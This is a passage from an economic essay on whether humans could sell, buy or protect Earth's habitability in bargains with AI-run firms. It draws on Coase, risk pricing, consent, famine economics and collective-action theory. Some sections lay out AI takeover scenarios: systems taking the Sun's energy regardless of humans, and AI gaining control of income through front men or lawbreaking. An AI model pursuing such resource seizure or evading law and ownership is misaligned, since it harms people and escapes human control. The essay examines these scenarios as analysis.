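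Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, agrees with much of Broome's argument but defends pricing small risks. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. This hardly matters for a small risk, but as the risk grows, the compensation a person requires rises much faster than their loss of well-being, and at certain death it has no limit. She therefore rejects money as a measure only for large risks. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) summarises Ulph's reply to Broome, which traced the problem to adding up people's well-being in the first place.

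Hammitt and Treich give a formula that shows how the compensation grows. Take someone with wealth *w* and a chance *p* of surviving, for whom every dollar is worth the same while he lives and nothing once he dies. To accept an extra risk *x* of death, he needs

*xw*/(*p* − *x*).

A person who has 10 and would otherwise be sure to survive wants about 0.10 to accept a 1 per cent risk of death, 10 for a 50 per cent risk and 990 for a 99 per cent risk.

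Linnerooth, following the economist Michael Jones-Lee, thinks there is probably a limit, short of certain death, to the risk a person would accept for any amount of money. Bounded utility implies such a limit, which then depends on wealth. In Jones's version of the −1/*x* function, an average American has a well-being of 6 out of a possible 7, counting death as zero, so no sum would persuade them to accept an immediate risk of death above one in seven. For someone with a fifth of that income, well-being is only 2 out of 7, and the limit rises to five in seven. Very poor people may therefore accept risks for money that richer people would refuse at any price.

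One of Broome's simplifying assumptions, that the victim leaves no bequest, needs care here. A parent might accept death in return for a large payment to his children, although Linnerooth notes that caring about one's family could just as well make a person want to stay alive for them. A bequest gives humans a reason to sell only if somebody survives the conversion to receive it, in a habitat or away from Earth.

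The other assumption was that death is immediate. If the firms paid now and converted Earth in ten years, the sellers would have ten years to spend the money, so they might accept some price even without any habitat. People close to death from other causes might think that a good bargain. Anyone who expected to live much longer, or who wanted the next generation to live, would have reason to sell only if the money could buy survival.

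### Selling Earth in small risks

Humans who would refuse to sell the Earth outright may still agree to let the firms do things that each carry a small risk of making it uninhabitable, so the firms may never need to ask for the whole planet.

The humans with bounded utility and an income of 20 would not sell Earth at any price, but they would accept a 1 per cent risk of losing it for a permanent payment of about 0.25 a year. They would probably still be living on a habitable Earth when they spent the money, at an income where a little extra is useful. If the loss were certain, they would have to spend all the compensation in the habitats, where no amount would be enough.

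If humans sold 100 such risks separately, and the risks were independent, the chance of keeping Earth would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Whether this would be a mistake depends on how they set the prices. Suppose 100 regional governments each sold one risk at the same time, and each charged 0.25 as if its own were the only one. Humanity would receive 25 a year, but the same humans would have wanted about 37 a year if they had been selling all 100 risks together.

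The economist Alfred Kahn described this pattern in 1966 as the tyranny of small decisions. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes his point that a hundred consumers may each make choices that together produce a result they would have voted against. Even careful sellers can fall into this pattern, because each correctly prices the risk to a planet that is otherwise safe, and this one is not.

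Sellers who ignored small risks altogether would do worse. In Broome's example, people ask for nothing in return for a one-in-ten-million chance of being killed. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and count the cost as zero. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) object to such rules, which can imply that people should ignore a sure death.

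A single seller who kept track would do better. If each risk were worth 0.30 a year to the firms and they paid the full amount, the humans with an income of 20 would make eight sales and refuse the ninth, because their income would have risen to 22.4 and richer humans ask more for the next risk. Hammitt and Treich find the same tendency for risks of death, where people ask more for each further equal risk. After eight sales, humans would still have a 92 per cent chance of keeping Earth.

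The brake works only if the payments outlast the generation that agreed to them. Otherwise, the next generation would start again at 20 and make eight more sales for its own benefit, and the thirteenth generation would make the hundredth sale. Each generation would have bargained sensibly for itself, but the loss would fall mostly on people who took no part in the early sales.

### People who are not at the table

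Coase's result covers only people who can bargain. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, points out that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, although they have the most to lose if humanity ends. Eliminating transaction costs would not help them, because they do not exist yet.

Suppose the firms offer to pay now for the right to convert Earth in 150 years. If people care only about their own lives, and nobody now alive expects to live that long, they lose nothing by selling and would accept almost any sum, whether or not they are poor. The deal would be efficient among the people who made it, and bounded utility would not prevent it, because the sellers would never live without a habitable Earth.

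Humans care about their descendants, and a seller who cares enough will ask for more. But each generation decides how much weight to give the next, and the lecture shows how small that weight could be. If people discount future lives by 5 per cent a year, a rate within the range economists commonly apply to money, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

How serious the omission is depends partly on how to count people who might never be born. On what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the total view, each additional happy life makes the world better, so a sale that ended humanity would lose the value of all later lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. A seller who held the person-affecting view would still have to consider everyone alive at the time of conversion,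 including children born after the sale.

If humanity survives in habitats, then on either view later generations will live with a bargain they did not make. A perpetual payment would give them something in return. They might mind the loss less than the sellers did, having never walked outside. Or they might gladly return the money to have the planet back, but by then it would no longer be habitable.

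### Whether desperate people can consent

The humans who sell at an income of 5 do so because they are poor, and many people will feel that such a sale should not count. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay on how AI agents could bargain on people's behalf, gives the smaller example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory. Krier says the farmer sells because he needs cash now, not because the sale is efficient. But both parties prefer the sale to no sale, so it may well be efficient by the Pareto standard, and an objection to it has to rest on something other than inefficiency.

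In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer listed desperate exchanges among the trades a society may block. He had in mind laws such as minimum wages and limits on working hours, which stop people from accepting terms they would accept only out of desperation. A law against selling Earth's habitability would do the same on a much larger scale.

People usually defend desperate exchange by arguing that a ban takes away the best option of those who have few. In the model, humans with an income of 5 raise their standard of living by 12 per cent when they sell for 26.9. A ban would let them keep their planet but leave them poor. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has defended high prices in emergencies on similar grounds. On this view, a seller who charges a stranded family too much for a generator still does more for them than people who offer them nothing.

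Alan Wertheimer took a position between these in *Exploitation* (1996). He argued that a lack of good alternatives does not by itself make consent invalid, since a patient who must choose between losing a leg and dying can validly agree to the amputation. He thought a deal can still be exploitative when both sides gain and consent, because the stronger side takes an unfair share. This objection is about the price, so it supports paying humans closer to 30 than to 24 but does not by itself show that they should keep Earth.

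Consent is more doubtful when the buyer has caused the desperation. Firms that cut humans' income from 5 to 4 to make them sell would be threatening them as well as making an offer, and humans could fairly say they agreed under duress. If humans had become poor because machines did most work more cheaply, and nobody had planned to make them sell, the case would be harder to judge. People would disagree about whether the machines' owners owed the poor humans anything.

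The defence also assumes that humans must either sell or stay poor. Humans with an income of 5 would no longer accept an offer of 30 if their income rose above 6.5. An AI economy that could pay 26.9 a year for Earth could afford to give them just over 1.5 a year. The firms would have no commercial reason to do so, because they would lose a profitable purchase, but a government that could tax them might have a reason to require it.

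Krier would let AI agents negotiate over noise and exhaust fumes, but he says that a threat to civilisation itself "is not an externality to be bargained over" and leaves its prevention to the state. His examples are easily made nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which one person could impose on everyone else without their consent. A sale by humanity as a whole is different because the potential victims agree to it. Krier's limit applies more clearly when conversion would leave some people with nowhere to live, or when the loss would fall on people other than those who agreed to the sale.

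## What Earth is worth to an AI economy, and whether humans could afford it

The earlier examples assumed that conversion was worth 20 or 30 a year to the firms. The real figure would depend on how much they could earn from Earth, not on how rich they were. A firm that wants Earth as an industrial site will pay at most the extra profit it would make there over the next best site. If a computing plant would earn 100 a year on a converted Earth and 97 in orbit, the firm would pay at most 3 a year for the right to convert Earth.

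Great wealth helps the firms in other ways. A poor firm with a profitable plan may fail to raise the money for it, while a rich one can always pay the full 3. A rich firm can also credibly promise to pay every year for centuries, which matters to people who would use the money to buy air.

The profit limit applies only to buyers who want Earth for what it produces. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell's essay with Dwarkesh Patel on wealth after full automation, imagines quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Buyers who wanted Earth for its own sake would likewise offer more as they grew richer.

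### While industry stays on Earth

As long as firms can build little beyond Earth, nearly everything they could earn depends on it. Waste heat gives a rough idea of the stakes. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so industry could release nearly 300 times as much heat as it does today before that heat alone warmed Earth by 3 °C. If the machines could work on a surface 100 °C hotter, they could release about 17,000 times today's amount.

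These figures leave out melting ice, extra water vapour and other feedbacks, but they suggest that keeping Earth habitable would limit industry there to under 2 per cent of the size it could otherwise reach. If profit were proportional to energy use, humans without the entitlement to a habitable Earth would have to compensate the firms for the other 98 per cent of their potential profit. People with a tiny share of all wealth could not afford nearly that much.

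The firms might never want that much energy. But Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also expect that a human economy and an AI economy sharing one finite planet could conflict over energy, land and minerals. They add in a footnote that the two might not conflict if the AI economy operated entirely in space.

The confined phase could be short. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that self-replicating machines could take Mercury apart for building material in about three decades. If something like that is possible, humans would have to match the value of a converted Earth only until other sites became cheaper for the firms.

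### Once industry spreads through the solar system

An AI economy that collected sunlight all around the Sun would lose very little by leaving Earth its share. Earth has a radius *r* of 6,371 km and orbits at a distance *D* of about 150 million km. It blocks sunlight with a disc of area π*r*², while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4π*D*². The fraction that reaches Earth is

π*r*² / 4π*D*² = (*r* / 2*D*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

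or about one part in 2.2 billion. If income followed energy, and the price of Earth's light followed its share of the total, humans who owned one part in 2.2 billion of all wealth could just afford it.

Such humans would be poor only by comparison. Their share of the Sun's output would be over 8,000 times the energy that humanity uses now. But if the human economy stayed at its present size while the AI economy grew to use the whole Sun, humans would have about 5 parts in 100 trillion of the total. The sunlight that falls on Earth would then cost thousands of times more than they could afford.

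The price also depends on how the firms build their collectors. Because Earth moves, the gap that lets sunlight reach it has to move too. A simpler design leaves a band open along Earth's entire orbit. If the Sun were a point, this band would cover *r*/*D* of the sphere, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 94,000 times the area of the moving gap.

Seen from Earth, the Sun is a disc half a degree wide, and a collector in front of any part of it would dim the daylight. For collectors at Mercury's distance, a band left open to keep the whole disc clear would cover about 0.7 per cent of the sphere. Smarter designs would lose less sunlight. Collectors could turn edge-on as Earth passed behind them, or a second layer farther out could catch the light that came through the band and missed Earth. If humans were paying, both sides would gain by choosing the cheapest design that worked, just as Coase's neighbours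 would move away if that cost less than stopping the smoke.

Pricing Earth by its sunlight may also be a mistake. Collectors that used all the Sun's energy would give it off as heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, they would roughly double the energy arriving at Earth and warm it by 50 °C or more, so the firms would have to steer that heat away as well. Earth also contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the firms would value that rock and metal if building material ever became scarcer than light.

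Speed could matter more than either. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, delaying all future income by a year lowers its present value by about 5 per cent. The table uses that rate to convert the firms' cost for each way of sparing Earth's light into an equally costly delay.

| What the firms give up | Share of their income | Delay that would cost as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.3 seconds |
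| A band open all year, if the Sun were a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 hours |
| A band open all year that keeps the whole solar disc clear | 0.7 per cent | 54 days |

If keeping Earth habitable delayed the expansion into space by one day, the delay would cost the firms more than the sunlight would in either of the first two rows. Earth is therefore likely to be worth most to them early on, when they are building their first factories and launchers there. The firms might already have converted the planet by the time its sunlight was cheap enough for poor humans to buy.

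### Why a low price is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, used the same sunlight fraction in 2024 to answer people who expected superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared the AI to the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is proportional to $77 of that fortune. Arnault could easily spare $77, but a stranger who asks him for it should not expect to get it.

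The argument assumes that at least some AI systems will want all the energy they can get. If they were all satisfied with a few power stations, none would compete for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky expects some to want more because developers keep training systems to pursue harder goals more persistently and replace the ones that give up easily. Leaving a gap in the solar collectors for Earth's sunlight would slightly reduce what such a system could achieve, so it would do so only if it wanted Earth preserved or somebody paid it.

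People who think humans could earn the payment by working often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or design 100 circuits, and a person can write two reports or design one circuit. For each report it writes, the machine gives up one circuit it could have designed, while the person gives up only half a circuit. Both gain if the person writes reports and sells them to the machine for between half a circuit and one circuit each.

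The person then earns at most two circuits an hour. If food and shelter cost three, because machines are bidding for the same land and energy, the person starves despite having a job. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived, but for many of them the work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages could fall that far. In a standard production function, output is

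*Y* = *A L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (human and artificial), *K* is capital and *W* is land. Investment can multiply labour and capital but not land. If both grow *n*-fold while technology stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ. Trammell puts the share of income that goes to natural resources today at about 5 per cent. With *c* at 0.05, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital lowers wages by 29 per cent, and better technology could easily offset that. With *c* at 0.3, the same increase lowers them by 87 per cent.

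Barnett thinks that technological progress may well keep human wages up at first, but not once innovation approaches physical limits. In a purely human economy, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because workers die and labour becomes scarce. Machines that do the same work on less energy would remove that floor. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance that they will within a century.

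Not everyone accepts the comparison with horses. *What About the Horses* defends an earlier argument that artificial general intelligence will not make human labour worthless. It notes that critics such as Barnett mostly agree with that literal claim, but they dispute whether the labour would be worth enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* likewise concludes that comparative advantage guarantees neither a job for everyone who wants one nor pay above any particular level, and Yudkowsky seems to be right on this point.

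His claim that AI systems would not spare Earth for its own sake is less secure. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AI systems may care about humans a little, and that a little could be enough when the cost is so low. A system willing to spend a millionth of its income on keeping Earth habitable could pay for the light that reaches Earth 2,000 times over. But it would not pay to leave a whole band open, which would cost 40 times that budget.

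Yudkowsky replies that there are billions of things one could do with $77, so even a billionaire who gave money away at random would be unlikely to choose any particular one. But existing humans are not a random cause, because AI systems learn from human writing, and a system that took over the Sun's energy would have to decide what happened to the people already here.

An AI that cared slightly about humans might not preserve Earth for them. The bodies of 8 billion people use about 800 billion watts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. If the AI cared only whether people survived, it might find it cheaper to move them into artificial habitats than to preserve Earth.

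The other reply is that humans could live on what they own. Arnault will not give a stranger $77, but his company will sell $77 worth of champagne to anyone who can pay, whether or not he cares about them. Barnett similarly says that people could live well on dividends, welfare or charity after their wages had collapsed. Yudkowsky's argument shows that humans would probably have to pay for Earth. They could afford it only if they still had enough property and the firms respected their ownership.

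### Why humans would be poor

Today humans own all the land and all the company shares, directly or through firms and governments, because AI systems are not legal persons. Even if an AI ran a company, the company's profits would belong to the people who held its shares. Humanity would therefore have to lose ownership of these assets to become poor.

Growiec and colleagues describe several ways AI systems could come to control income. Managers might hand control of a company's income to its AI systems because competitors were doing so. A legal system might give AI the right to own property, or AI systems might act through human front men or break the law. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI systems control income and reinvest it, the human share of the economy will shrink towards zero, even if the AI systems respect every human property right.

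A second possibility is that a few humans stay rich while the rest become poor. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that in 2022 about 42 per cent owned no stocks. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house is of little use for making chips or robots. Humans as a group could then hold a large share of all wealth while most people owned almost nothing. That would be safer for Earth than universal poverty, because rich owners who wanted to stay might pay to keep it habitable, which would benefit everyone else too.

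Land ought to protect humans better than houses do. According to Anton Korinek's slides for the Technology Policy Institute (2021), the long-run gains from machines that replace workers go to whoever owns what nobody can make more of, mainly land and energy. This makes it harder to assume that humans would be poor, because if Earth's surface became valuable to the AI economy while they still owned it, they would be rich. They could be poor while it was valuable only if they had already lost the land, perhaps by selling it while it was cheap. Land is cheap now; Trammell notes that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

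Scarcity does not always make land expensive, however. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which automation makes some goods very cheap while the supply of another, such as land, stays fixed. The rent on the fixed good rises only if people spend less in total on the automated goods, which leaves them more to spend on the fixed one. If they buy so much more of the automated goods that their total spending on them rises, the rent falls. But the model assumes that automated production uses no land, so it leaves out how an AI economy that covered fields with solar panels would push rents up.

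Song's formula for who gets to use the land is more helpful here. Suppose everyone divides what is left after buying automated goods in the same way, spending a fraction *δ* of it on the use of land. A group's share of that use is then

(1 − *δ*) × its share of other purchasing power + *δ* × its share of the land.

If *δ* is one half, and humans own half the land but almost nothing else, they use a quarter of the land and rent the other quarter to the firms. If they had sold their land and spent the proceeds, they would use almost none. Song discloses that AI tools did much of the work on the paper and that its proofs still need a final check by hand, but this formula can be derived in a few lines from the model's budgets.

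### How a share of wealth shrinks

Suppose humans start with a reasonable share of all wealth. Trammell lists four conditions under which shares stop changing once machines do all the work: everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction, earns the same return and suffers no sudden losses. Trammell's essay is about inequality among humans, but the same arithmetic applies to humans and firms that own themselves.

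Humans would find saving the hardest condition to meet, because they have to eat, while machines can reinvest nearly everything. Suppose the two sides start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but humans spend 5 per cent of their wealth each year and the firms spend nothing. After about a century, humans could no longer afford the widest band in the earlier table. After two centuries they could not afford the narrower one, and after about 430 years not even the light that falls on Earth.

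Spending matters this much only if it keeps pace with wealth. Suppose humans start with wealth of 100, earn 20 per cent a year and always spend 5 a year. Their share never falls below three quarters of its original size, because their spending becomes trivial relative to their wealth. If they instead raised their spending by 10 per cent a year, they would still keep half. Humans who raised their spending more slowly than their wealth allowed might therefore keep enough to buy Earth.

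This also limits the prediction by Growiec and colleagues that the human share will vanish. In their account, humans keep their capital in a slow human economy alongside a fast AI economy. If humans were allowed to invest in the AI economy, those who put their savings there would not fall behind for that reason.

Humans might still earn lower returns than the firms. Rich investors can buy into young private companies that small savers cannot invest in, and Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. If humans' returns were one percentage point lower than the firms' each year, their share of wealth would halve about every 70 years. Companies could also dilute human shareholders by issuing new shares to insiders for less than the shares were worth.

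A tax could force people to give up land they never meant to sell, even if it was not aimed at them. Some economists favour taxing land on its value in its most profitable use, because such a tax does not reduce the supply of land. A family growing wheat on a site suitable for a data centre would be taxed on what a data centre operator could pay for the land. If the tax took most of that value, the family would have to leave.

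A better use of such revenue would be to pay it to humans. Fixed resources can be taxed without reducing their supply, so the gains can compensate those who lose from automation, according to *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a summary of a 2017 paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* goes further, proposing to make "the future" a commons owned by all humans, so that an AI would have to pay them for any part it used up. Either scheme would give humans an income even if they had no job or savings.

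Humans whose share was shrinking would also do better to buy a permanent right to Earth's light early than to rent it every year, because a rent that rose with the AI economy would eventually exceed their income.

### Losing Earth without selling it

Poor people could lose the use of Earth even if nobody damaged its air or climate or broke a contract. Firms that bought farmland for solar panels would reduce the supply of food and raise its price. People who owned no land would keep their legal rights but might not be able to afford food.

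Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect that one party's buying or selling has on others only through prices. A factory that buys up the local water harms a farmer this way by making water more expensive, whereas smoke that kills the farmer's crop does harm directly. Economists do not usually count harm through prices as an inefficiency, because somebody else gains what the buyer loses. If the price of 100 tonnes of grain rises by $10 a tonne, the buyers lose $1,000 and the sellers gain $1,000. The higher price also moves the water or grain to whoever will pay most for it, as an efficient market does.

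Exceptions arise when people lack information or cannot insure themselves. Bruce Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in 1986 that price changes can then leave everyone worse off than they need to be. But the Coase theorem assumes full information and costless bargaining, so people who cannot afford food cannot make this argument under it. They have no legal right to cheap bread, so the firms don't have to buy such a right from them.

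Rough present-day figures show how large the effect could be. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, worth perhaps $800. A hectare of solar farm can produce electricity worth around $35,000. Panels have not replaced wheat everywhere because they are expensive to install and demand for electricity is limited. Suppose panels became much cheaper and AI firms would buy any amount of power, so that a solar farm cleared $8,000 a hectare after costs. Farmers would grow wheat only if it earned them at least as much, which means a price of about $2,300 a tonne. Someone who eats 200 kilograms of grain a year and lives on $2 a day would have to spend over 60 per cent of that income on raw grain.

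*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* claims that voluntary trade in a free market makes people richer, so even people who owned no capital would be better off than now. A trade does benefit the people who make it, but it can leave others worse off. If a farmer leases his wheat field to a power company, both gain, but the labourer who used to buy his wheat pays more for bread. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, count such shifts in the prices of labour, land and capital as one of the two main ways AI affects inequality, along with the profit that goes to innovators.

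Famines have happened in much this way. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen estimated that the Bengal famine of 1943 killed about three million people. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. War spending had created a boom in Calcutta, where the government and large employers supplied many workers with cheap food. The price of rice nearly tripled in about eight months. Rural wages rose far less, and labourers, fishermen and craftsmen starved because what they had to sell no longer bought enough rice.

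Sen used "entitlement" for everything a person can lawfully obtain by working, trading or owning, which is broader than the single legal right it has meant so far in this report. He wrote that starvation deaths can "reflect legality with a vengeance", because people can starve when these lawful means fail, even if there is enough food and nobody steals it.

Historians still disagree about how much a food shortage contributed to the Bengal famine. Peter Bowbrick and Mark Tauger have claimed that the harvest was much worse than the official statistics showed, which would make the shortage a larger part of the explanation. Even if they are right, high prices still determined who went hungry. Buying farmland for solar panels would combine the two causes, since it would both raise the price of food and reduce how much is grown.

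Sen's remedy was to restore people's ability to buy food, for example by paying them for public works, because traders will bring grain to people who have money. This would work for humans facing an AI economy if somebody provided the money and enough farmland remained. A legal right to breathable air and a tolerable climate would not by itself provide money or farmland, so people with that right but no land or income could go hungry even if the planet stayed habitable.

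## Bargains among billions of people and many firms

The earlier models treated humanity as a single bargainer with one income and one set of preferences, but billions of people would have to deal with one another as well as with the firms. Medema recounts that in his 1959 article on radio frequencies, which led to *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase accepted that large numbers of people and missing information could make private deals too expensive, and that this strengthened the case for regulation. Some of the difficulty would remain even if bargaining cost nothing.

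### Buying Earth together

Suppose the firms hold the right to convert Earth, and humanity consists of ten people with an income of 10 each. As before, each would pay up to 8.8 to keep Earth habitable, so together they would pay up to 88. The firms ask for 60. If each person pays 6, they each have 4 left and still live on a habitable Earth. This is much better for them than conversion, which would leave each as well off as having 1.2 on a habitable Earth.

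But nobody can withhold a habitable Earth from a person who hasn't paid for it. Someone who stays out of the bargain while the other nine pay 6.67 each gets the same planet and keeps his whole income of 10. Economists call this free riding.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier accounts of the theorem missed part of what "voluntary" means. People first decide individually whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain with one another. In their model of a shared good, the results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.

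The ten-person example has a similar range. Seven people can afford the price at 8.57 each, but six can't, because they would have to give up everything they have. If exactly seven take part, Earth stays habitable. None of the seven wants to leave, since the purchase would then fail, and none of the other three wants to join. But the seven who pay keep only about 1.4 each while the other three keep 10, so everyone would prefer to be one of the three.

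If people cannot settle who pays, each might decide at random whether to join. This is stable when each person joins with a probability of about 22 per cent, because joining and staying out are then equally good for them. The chance that at least seven of the ten join is then about 1 in 700.

Dixit and Olson also found that even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient result. In the example, each of the seven is only 0.23 better off than if the purchase failed, so a participation fee of 0.25 would keep them away. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play the two-stage game in a laboratory, and the outcome again fell short of full efficiency.

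Dixit and Olson's solution is a kind of coercion. In the example, a government could tax everyone 6, buy the right, and leave all ten people better off than they would be after conversion. But Earth has nearly 200 governments, and each might hope the others would pay.

People might also fail to buy Earth because nobody knows what it is worth to anyone else. Suppose half of them would pay 8.8, while the other half would be content in artificial habitats and would pay only the 4 that a habitat costs. They would pay 6.4 on average, so buying is efficient if the firms ask for 6 per person. But a person who would pay 8.8 can claim that he would pay only 4. His only reason to be honest is that lying might prevent the purchase, and in a large group one person's answer hardly affects whether it happens. Whoever collects the money can therefore raise little more than 4 per person, which is too little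 to buy Earth.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, assume that everyone has to agree to a change, that each person alone knows what it is worth to him, and that one person's value reveals nothing about another's. They prove that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to an efficient change falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that the change is efficient.

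This problem would disappear if Earth were cheap enough. If the firms asked for 3 per person, everyone would accept a flat charge of 3, and nobody could gain by lying about what Earth was worth to them. Firms in an AI economy that had spread through the solar system might ask that little. But people could still free-ride by staying out of the bargain.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar conclusion even if people know a lot about their neighbours. They study procedures whose outcome depends on what preferences people report but not on who reports them. People who would gain from a change understate their gains to pay less, and people who would lose exaggerate their losses to receive more. As the group grows, bargaining either leaves things almost as they were or becomes coercive.

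Lehrer and Neeman's real-world example is oil. When several landowners sit above one oil field, each has a reason to pump quickly before the others do, but they could usually get more from the field by running it as a single operation. They cite Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins, who found that as late as 1975 owners had not fully combined their operations in as many as 60 per cent of Oklahoma's fields and 80 per cent of Texas's. By then, more than a century had passed since the first American discovery, and people generally agreed that combining was efficient.

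Large numbers of parties therefore tend to preserve whatever rights the law assigns at the start. If the firms hold the right, humans may fail to buy Earth even when it is worth more to them than to the firms. If humans hold it, the same difficulties will tend to keep Earth habitable, even when selling would leave everyone better off, but only if the buyer needs every human's consent.

### Selling Earth one share at a time

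Suppose ten people each own one share in the right to a habitable Earth, and a buyer who holds any four shares may convert Earth. Each owner loses 44 if Earth is converted, whether or not he sold. The buyer offers each owner 1 for his share, or 45 if his sale is pivotal, meaning that Earth would have stayed habitable without it. A sale is pivotal only if exactly four people sell.

| How many of the other nine sell | Owner's result if he sells | Owner's result if he refuses |
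| --- | --- | --- |
| Two or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 45 − 44 = 1 | 0 |
| Four or more | 1 − 44 = −43 | −44 |

Each owner is better off by 1 if he sells, whatever the others do, so all ten sell. The buyer needs only four shares, so no single sale decides the outcome. The buyer pays 10 in total, and the owners lose 440.

The example adapts an idea from Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007). He imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green area and a developer who wants to buy it cheaply and build on it. The sale needs two votes out of three. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if his vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no vote is decisive and the developer pays almost nothing. The neighbours can't save the green area by talking it over beforehand, because each of them still does better by voting yes.

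This outcome is inefficient as well as unfair. The buyer would convert Earth even for a gain of 20, although a single owner who bore the whole loss of 440 would not sell for less than that. Segal (1997), in *Contracting with Externalities*, showed that when one party makes offers to many others and each deal harms those who refuse, that party has a reason to make too many deals, because the harm lowers the payment needed to get people to sign.

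The offer works only if the owners believe it. The buyer expects to pay 10, but it would owe 180 if exactly four people sold. If the buyer had little money apart from the 20 it hoped to gain from conversion, an owner who feared being the fourth seller would have good reason to refuse. A rich firm could reassure the owners by depositing 180 with a third party, expecting to pay out 10 and take back 170. Dal Bó adds that a long-lived buyer may keep its promises to protect its reputation with the next group it wants to influence. Ten humans with a total income of 100 could not make the same kind of offer to a committee of firms if it required a deposit of 180.

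Dal Bó thinks his model may help explain why influence over politicians seems so cheap. He cites American data in which certain interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. This is suggestive, but cheap influence has other possible explanations, and the figure does not show that anyone made the kind of offer he models.

With billions of owners, the buyer might not need to promise the 45. An owner would compare the price of his share with 44 times the chance that his own sale was pivotal. Suppose the buyer needed 40 per cent of 8 billion shares, and each owner independently sold with a probability of exactly 40 per cent. The chance that any one owner's sale was pivotal would be about 1 in 110,000, so an owner would sell for about 0.0004. If the expected share of sellers were much higher or lower, the chance would be far smaller.

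Segal likewise found that when there are many people and who accepts is somewhat random, the result approaches one in which nobody thinks his own choice matters. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) found that a vote buyer facing committee members with uncertain preferences can gain by bribing more members than it needs, because each member is then less likely to be decisive and will accept a smaller bribe.

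Owners would be more expensive to buy off if they disliked the act of selling itself. If each owner felt 5 worse about selling, whatever happened to Earth, the buyer would have to offer each one 6 instead of 1, raising its total bill from 10 to 60. Publicity can have a similar effect. Dal Bó points out that legislators who vote in public may lose their seats for voting the wrong way, even when their votes don't affect the outcome.

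The owners could also contract with one another before any buyer appears. Dal Bó considers contracts that fine members for voting yes and reward them for voting no, but notes that members would need a lot of money and reliable enforcement. Poor owners might manage with a simpler contract, under which anyone who sells must give the price to those who refused, so selling would earn nothing. This contract would still need a court that could discover secret payments. The owners would also have to sign it early, because a buyer who arrived first could offer each owner a little money not to sign, and a lot if that owner's signature would have been decisive.

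### When everyone must agree

If the buyer needs all ten shares, every sale is pivotal, because a single refusal would keep Earth habitable. The same offer then costs the buyer 450.

| What the buyer needs and offers | Buyer pays | Owners lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four shares, with a higher price for a pivotal sale | 10 | 440 |
| Four shares, with a price of 45 offered to four owners | 180 | 440 |
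| All ten shares | 450 | 440 |

The middle row assumes a law that stops the buyer from making one owner's price depend on what the others do. To be sure of getting four shares, the buyer would have to compensate four owners in full. The other six would lose Earth and receive nothing.

Dal Bó also asks whether a committee could protect itself by switching to unanimity after hearing the offers. The buyer could then no longer get its way without paying. But if the switch needed unanimous support, the buyer could block it by fully compensating just one member. The defence stops all inefficient purchases only if any member can impose the unanimity rule alone. In the example, any single owner would need the power to insist that no sale of a share of Earth counts until all ten owners have sold.

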